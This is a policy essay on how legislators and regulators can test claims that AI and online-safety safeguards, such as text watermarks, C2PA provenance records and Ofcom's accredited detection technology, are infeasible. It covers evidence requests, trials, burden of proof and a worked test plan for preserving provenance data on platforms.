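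Competition helped to show what was possible. Catalyst makers publicly contradicted the carmakers, and Volvo and Saab hoped that cleaner engines would protect their American sales. When no rival would profit from showing that a rule is feasible, a regulator hears mainly from companies that benefit if it isn't. These cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, but a regulator can check for all of them before setting a deadline.

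### How far software resembles cars

A carmaker in the 1970s needed about two years to prepare its factories for a new model, and a durability test meant driving 50,000 miles. An AI company can try a watermark on a small part of its traffic and withdraw it the same day, as Google could when it tested one in Gemini. A company's claim that it needs several years is therefore less persuasive for a change to its own software than for a new engine. The claim is more persuasive for cameras, or for a system that requires many companies to agree. Catalytic converters also depended on other companies. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so the EPA had to make oil companies supply unleaded petrol before carmakers could rely on converters.

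Because AI advances quickly, any judgement of feasibility also goes out of date sooner. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes advances so far as rapid but uneven, and future capabilities as hard to predict. An honest claim that a detector is not yet feasible may be wrong a year later, even if a related problem has seen no progress.

Outsiders could measure a car's emissions with standard equipment, and the EPA subpoenaed test results from converter manufacturers and from carmakers that hadn't applied for a delay. A watermark's detection rate is harder to measure without access to the company's detector. Guha and colleagues also found that no US agency was well placed or equipped to audit AI systems, so the information gap between companies and regulators may be wider in AI than it was in the car industry.

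People also attack watermarks, filters and age checks in ways that no one could attack catalytic converters. Once engineers had made a converter that lasted 50,000 miles, no one could publish a tool that stopped it working in every car overnight. For some attacks on watermarks, there is a proof that the attacker wins if certain premises hold. The history of car standards is a good reason to doubt a company that says a safeguard is too expensive or can't be ready in time, but it is little help in judging a claim that a determined attacker will defeat the safeguard.

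## How policymakers can test a claim of infeasibility

A legislator who hears that a safeguard is impossible often has little time, a small staff and no access to the company's systems. Some ways of checking the claim require only a letter, while others cost millions of pounds. It makes sense to start with the cheap ones and stop once the answer is clear enough for the decision.

### Start with a letter

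The easiest way to test a claim of infeasibility is to ask whoever makes it to restate it in testable form, specifying the safeguard, performance, opponent, responsible party, cost and date. The reply also shows whether anyone has run a test. In June 2024, the Californian senator could have asked TechNet which text watermarks its members had tried, on how many words, and with what detection rate. A company may define the task so strictly that any attempt would fail, so the legislator should write the specification and ask the company to respond to it.

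Legislators could borrow the method that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, designed for grading written evidence about software that detects terrorist content and child sexual abuse. In the draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or apparently misleading evidence earns 0. A developer that offered limited evidence on five questions would get 5 points out of 25, so it couldn't pass by answering everything vaguely. TechNet, which cited one group of researchers for its claim that platforms "cannot" watermark text, would have earned 1 point at most.

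The next step is to check what companies already offer, including in other countries. A working product or feature refutes the claim that nobody can build it, and finding one takes only staff time. But the lack of a product is weak evidence of infeasibility, because companies may be waiting until a law forces them to act. Outsiders' claims that a safeguard is easy need checking too. Brendan Quinn, who runs the news metadata organisation IPTC, said that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. But his organisation wants platforms to read its metadata, and the talent of their engineers doesn't show that a system would work on a billion pictures.

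Old evidence can make a rule look more or less feasible than it now is. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) summarised a workshop held at Google in October 2023 and concluded that research fell short of what the new AI rules needed. By 2026 the paper was mainly evidence about the state of research in 2023. Three of its 14 authors worked for Google, which a legislator should know, although it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

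### Documents and access

If a company doesn't give a useful answer, a regulator may be able to compel one. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. These powers are for enforcing the Act's rules on such models, so a regulator who wants to inspect a social network's compression software needs a different legal basis. Ofcom sent compulsory information requests to developers of detection technology while preparing its standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its annual report on notices*.

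Compulsory requests can reveal what a company has tried and why it stopped, but only if the regulator asks the right question. A company with an unreleased prototype can truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it offers a text watermark. A better request would cover every method the company has tested since 2022, with the results. Companies might respond by testing less so that they have less to disclose, but a duty to test helps to prevent this. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice on marking calls on providers to keep testing and updating their tools. Those tests should produce results that a regulator can request.

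Companies object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps attackers. Paul Friedl's article on Verfassungsblog calls the second problem a "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it. This is a good reason to keep a watermark's key secret, but a regulator can measure error rates without seeing the key. It could collect 1,000 marked passages through ordinary accounts, mix them with 1,000 passages written by people, and send them to the company without saying which are which. If the company's detector flags 900 of the marked passages and 10 of the others, its detection rate is 90 per cent and its false positive rate is 1 per cent. The regulator can publish those rates and keep the details of any successful attack confidential.

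A regulator that lacks the staff to test a claim itself may rely on outside auditors. Guha and colleagues warn that it then has to trust the auditors to be independent and accurate, which is difficult to ensure. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may lose a customer by reporting unfavorable findings. The regulator can reduce this problem by assigning the auditor itself and charging the company a fee.

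### Studies, trials and prizes

Independent studies are useful when the disagreement is about what published methods can do. Before the code was finished, the European Commission ordered three, one on marking text, one on audio, and one on images and video. Such studies can't cover methods that companies keep to themselves, and they go out of date quickly. The image and video study was finished in October 2025, seven months before the Commission published it.

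A trial measures actual products under the same conditions. Vendors can skew a trial in their favour if they choose which claims to test, a weakness of Australia's trial of age checks. To prevent this, the organiser should publish the tasks and pass marks before vendors apply, pay outsiders to attack the products, and publish the failures. Fábrega and colleagues argue that government action may help bring about independent assessments of this kind, which companies have little commercial reason to arrange.

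In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC estimated how much independent testing would add to the cost of Britain's planned accreditation scheme.

| Cost | Audit of developers' evidence | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

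These estimates are rough. Testing is expensive here partly because the testers need secure storage for illegal images and the legal right to hold them. A trial of watermarks or provenance records needs only harmless files, so it should cost much less.

Prizes and grants can bring in people who don't work for the regulated companies. Britain's Safety Tech Challenge funded prototypes for detecting child abuse images in encrypted services, and academics then used the prototypes to test an evaluation framework. The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, recommended that framework to Ofcom and urged the regulator to consider security and human rights as well as accuracy. A prize that pays only for success costs little if nobody wins, but then the regulator can't tell whether the task was impossible or the prize too small. A winning prototype may also fail in a real service. Ofcom's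 *Summary of consultation responses* mentions the risk that outside developers can't test their tools on the service that would have to run them.

### Who has to prove it

Suppose a platform's engineer testifies that its software can't preserve provenance data, the state's engineer testifies that it can, and the judge finds them equally convincing. The side with the burden of proof loses. California's clause forbids platforms to strip provenance data "to the extent technically feasible", but it doesn't specify which side has that burden. A court might make the state prove feasibility, because the words are part of the prohibition, or it might treat infeasibility as an excuse that the platform has to prove.

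Dividing the burden of proof according to who has the information is usually fairer than placing it all on one side. If the regulator had to prove everything, a company could win by keeping poor records. A company that had to prove no method could ever work would have to rule out methods nobody had thought of yet. The company should therefore first have to produce its tests, designs and cost estimates, and the regulator should then have to identify a method that would work and explain why. The D.C. Circuit divided the burden roughly this way in the 1973 car case.

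In the EU, a provider can avoid much of this argument by following the code of practice. Friedl explains that following the code creates a presumption of compliance with the marking duty once the Commission approves it. Providers may use other methods, but with less legal certainty.

A legal standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve, without new legislation. If courts apply it case by case, it can follow the technology closely, but a company may learn that it has fallen behind only when it loses a case. With a code or technical annex, companies know in advance what to do, but the document becomes outdated unless someone revises it. A regulator could combine the two by publishing a minimum detection rate each year and requiring companies to explain any result below it.

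When only some companies have difficulty complying, a temporary waiver is more precise than a clause that excuses anything infeasible. The applicant names the obstacle, shows what it has tried and gives a date by which it expects to comply. After that date the duty applies unless the company makes a new case. The public loses some months of protection under a waiver, and waivers fail if the regulator renews them routinely. A fee roughly equal to what the company saves by not complying would remove the incentive to delay and be fairer to rivals that have already paid for the safeguard.

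Waivers are also one answer to the objection that small developers may be unable to comply with a rule that large ones can meet. Guha and colleagues warn that some AI rules could entrench powerful incumbents. A regulator that tests a safeguard only at Google might conclude that it is easy to build, when a company with five engineers would need a year. The regulator should include at least one small developer in the test. If that developer depends on a supplier's model, placing a duty on the supplier may work better than giving the developer a waiver it has to keep renewing.

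### How Europe decides what factories can achieve

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive provides a way to set a standard using data from many companies. For each industry, such as glass-making or waste incineration, a European Commission bureau in Seville brings together national authorities, companies and environmental groups. Plants report their emissions, equipment and operating conditions. The group uses the data to identify the "best available techniques" and the range of emissions that plants achieve with them. After member states vote, the Commission adopts the group's conclusions, and authorities normally have four years to update existing plants' permits to match.

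Suppose 40 glassworks report between 3 and 40 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of waste gas, and the ten with a certain filter all report less than 10 milligrams. A company that calls a limit of 10 milligrams infeasible then has to explain how its furnace differs from the furnaces at those ten glassworks. A technique counts as available only if the industry can use it on a suitable scale at a viable cost, but it doesn't need to be in use in the company's own country. An authority may allow a plant higher emissions if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the limit disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

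For AI, companies would gain less from keeping a good method to themselves under this process, because regulators would collect results from every large provider. Several platforms could each report how many of the same 1,000 test files kept their provenance records. If two platforms preserved the records in 950 files and the rest preserved none, the others would have to explain any claim that preservation is infeasible. Friedl proposes something similar, a regulator-led forum in which AI companies, platforms and others would have to take part. The EU's code provides only for a taskforce that its signatories are encouraged to join.

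The factory process relies on techniques already in use, so it is less suited to forcing AI companies to invent new ones. It is also slow. The EU aims to update each industry's reference document within eight years, and a watermark standard that old would predate ChatGPT. A version for software would need new results at least once a year, which is possible because running 1,000 files through a platform takes far less time than monitoring a furnace.

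### Britain's accredited technology

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a company to use a detection technology only after Ofcom, or someone it appoints, has found that the technology meets minimum standards of accuracy approved by the government. The order, called a "Technology Notice", can require the company to use the technology to find child sexual abuse content in public or private messages, or terrorist content in public ones.

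Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, send the company a warning and consider its response. It must also conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, taking into account privacy, freedom of expression and any less intrusive measures. The notice can last for up to 36 months after the deadline for compliance, and Ofcom must review it before it ends. If no suitable technology exists for child abuse content, Ofcom can instead order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find one. When Ofcom sets the timetable, it must consider the company's size and how far the technology has developed.

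The accuracy standards are less demanding than they may sound. The May 2026 draft requires a technology to score at least 80 points out of 100 for its performance evidence, at least 40 for each of the other 15 objectives, and at least 60 overall. The 80 points are a score for evidence, not an accuracy rate. If Ofcom asked five questions about performance, a developer could reach 80 with full marks on four of them and nothing on the fifth. The draft requires developers to measure false positives but sets no maximum rate. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 10,000 would flag 100,000 a day on a service that carried a billion pictures daily.

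In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed following the audit with independent performance tests. In May 2026, Ofcom advised the government to leave these tests out of the standards. Accreditation would then depend mainly on developers' evidence, which is a serious weakness because developers have a commercial interest in passing. The tests would cost a few million pounds, a modest sum for technology that might scan millions of people's private messages.

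Accreditation also can't settle the main dispute, which is about end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the provider can't scan it on its servers. It would have to scan the message on the sender's device before encryption or change the encryption. When a provider says scanning is infeasible, it may mean that scanning is impossible with its present design, or that any workable design would destroy the privacy it has promised. An accuracy test can't resolve the second claim, because even a perfect scanner would have to read the messages.

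Under the Act, a notice to use accredited technology also requires the provider to make any design changes needed for the technology to work effectively, which must be proportionate according to the Act's explanatory notes. The Act doesn't require Ofcom to consider technical feasibility before issuing a notice, but Ofcom has promised in its guidance to do so. Under the draft guidance, this should take into account how a service is configured. In their consultation response, Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn asked Ofcom to spell out what that means for services with end-to-end encryption. Without a clear answer, neither Ofcom nor the provider knows whether encryption is a reason not to issue a notice or something a notice can require the provider to change.

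A notice to one company might also achieve little. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) argues that people who share illegal content would move to another messaging service, so Ofcom would probably have to order all providers at once to scan. Providers might then remove encryption for all their British users. Apple stopped offering end-to-end encryption for some British iCloud data after receiving an order under a different law. The campaigners' objection concerns the rule's consequences, so it would remain serious even if the scanning technology were highly accurate.

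In February 2026, Ofcom reported to Parliament that it had issued no Technology Notices and that the system wasn't yet in operation, because the government hadn't approved any standards. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. PUBLIC had estimated that an accreditation scheme would take 6 to 14 months to design and set up, and that each accreditation might take another 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom had started from nothing in September, the first technology would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028, and a notice would come later. Ofcom may be faster, since it began preparing well before September.

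Accreditations also need an expiry date. PUBLIC's study discusses a four-year period and possibly rechecking a technology after a significant update. Four years is a long time when both the software and the ways of evading it change every few months. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, suggested a pre-accreditation stage for emerging technologies. This could help small developers, as long as regulators don't mistake early approval for proof that a tool works.

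### Acting before the evidence is complete

These tools all take time, so a company that can't win the argument may still gain by asking for another study. This is a central worry in the debate over evidence-based AI policy. Supporters of waiting point to fears that didn't come true. Guha and colleagues recall the alarm in 2010 that amateur biologists might build dangerous viruses. It faded when it turned out that most of them were still learning the basics. Opponents of waiting reply that harm may occur before anyone can prove it, and that companies hold much of the evidence that regulators are told to wait for.

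Whether to require a safeguard now or wait for a trial depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a safeguard has a 70 per cent chance of being feasible and would prevent £10 million of harm a month. If it is required now and proves infeasible, companies will waste £60 million trying to comply. A year-long trial would cost £2 million. Acting now has an expected cost of £18 million (30 per cent of £60 million). Waiting has an expected cost of £86 million (£2 million for the trial plus 70 per cent of £120 million in harm over the year). If the safeguard would prevent only £1 million of harm a month, the expected cost of waiting falls to £10.4 million, making it the better choice.

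Legislators can often pass a law that takes effect a year later and run the trial in the meantime. Companies need some time to prepare anyway, and the law can allow a waiver if the trial result is unfavourable. This works less well when a mistake is hard to reverse. If a service removes encryption and a leak exposes its users' messages, restoring the encryption won't make those messages private again. An order to scan private messages therefore needs stronger evidence in advance than an order to keep a provenance record.

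### Testing the claim that platforms cannot preserve provenance data

Suppose a trade association tells California's attorney general that "platforms cannot preserve provenance data". The state's ban on stripping such data also covers files that users download, according to the final text of AB 2713 as reproduced by GovBuddy. The association's claim has to be more specific before anyone can test it.

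| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A C2PA record that software can still verify after the platform has processed the file |
| Performance | At least 95 per cent of files in every test group |
| Opponent | None: ordinary users post and download files with default settings |
| Who must act | Each platform with more than 2 million monthly users |
| Cost | No more than 1 per cent of the platform's spending on storing and delivering media |
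| Date | 1 January 2027 |

The regulator would have to choose the 95 per cent figure and the cost limit, since California's clause contains neither. The test excludes screenshots because the record is lost before the platform receives the file.

The technical difficulty is that platforms resize and compress pictures, so the hash in the old record no longer matches the file. The platform has to add a new signed record, as editing software does. The test must therefore check that the record is valid, not just that the file contains one.

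The test set could have four groups of 300 files: AI images, camera photographs, short videos, and files that other software has already edited. The files should come from several companies, because IPTC found that OpenAI and Google use different versions of C2PA. Testers would post the files from ordinary accounts, download them and check the records. They would also post 300 files with damaged signatures. If a platform signed those as genuine, forgers could make a fake record look genuine by uploading the file and downloading it again.

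With 300 files, chance has little effect on the result. A platform that preserves 95 per cent of records would keep 285 of the 300 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the regulator fails any platform that keeps fewer than 278, it will wrongly fail this one about 3 per cent of the time. A platform that preserves 85 per cent would almost never pass.

If one platform passed the test for a group of files, that would refute the claim that platforms can't do it for that kind of file. If every platform failed, that might be because none had tried. So the regulator should also pay a small team to build a system that resizes, compresses and signs files, and run the same test on it.

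In the Washington Post's test, all eight platforms removed the record from a video, but that doesn't show that they couldn't have kept it. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* reports that Cloudflare, which stores and delivers images for other websites, can preserve the records while transforming images. A software company's blog is weak evidence, but testers could check the claim quickly, and image transformation is the step that causes the difficulty.

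The cost depends on the design. If an average picture takes up 200 kilobytes and its record 10, sending the record every time someone views the picture adds 5 per cent to the data delivered, well over the limit. Suppose instead that the platform stores the record and sends it only when a user downloads the picture or asks about its origin, which happens in one view out of 50. Delivery then grows by 0.1 per cent and storage by 5 per cent. If storage is a tenth of the platform's media costs, the total rises by about 0.6 per cent. For this design to comply, a court would have to accept that a linked record hasn't been stripped. The regulator should also ask any company that has done this work how many hours its engineers spent on it, because labour may cost more than the extra data.

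Until someone runs the test, a regulator could provisionally judge the claim for each kind of content. For ordinary images that arrive with a valid record, the claim is probably false, and a platform that keeps stripping the records should have to explain why it can't preserve them as Cloudflare does. For video, the claim is unproven. Platforms often cut videos into short segments at several levels of quality, which complicates signing, so a platform that shows its test results could reasonably get a waiver until 1 July 2027.

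Messaging services need a separate test. California's definition of a large platform includes mass messaging services, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In an encrypted service, the app on the sender's phone compresses the picture, so the app would also have to sign the new record. A signing key is harder to protect on millions of phones than on a company's own servers, so success at a social network wouldn't show that a messaging service could do the same.

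A platform that can't keep the record in the file may still be able to recover it through a watermark or fingerprint, as the US National Security Agency and its partners describe in *Content Credentials* (2025). A regulator might accept this as a temporary measure for video if the platform shows that it recovers the right record for at least 95 per cent of the test files.

The regulator should review the verdict on 1 July 2027, when the waivers end, or sooner if C2PA changes its standard or a supplier releases a better compression tool. Each review should use new test files, because a platform could otherwise adjust its software to pass the old test.
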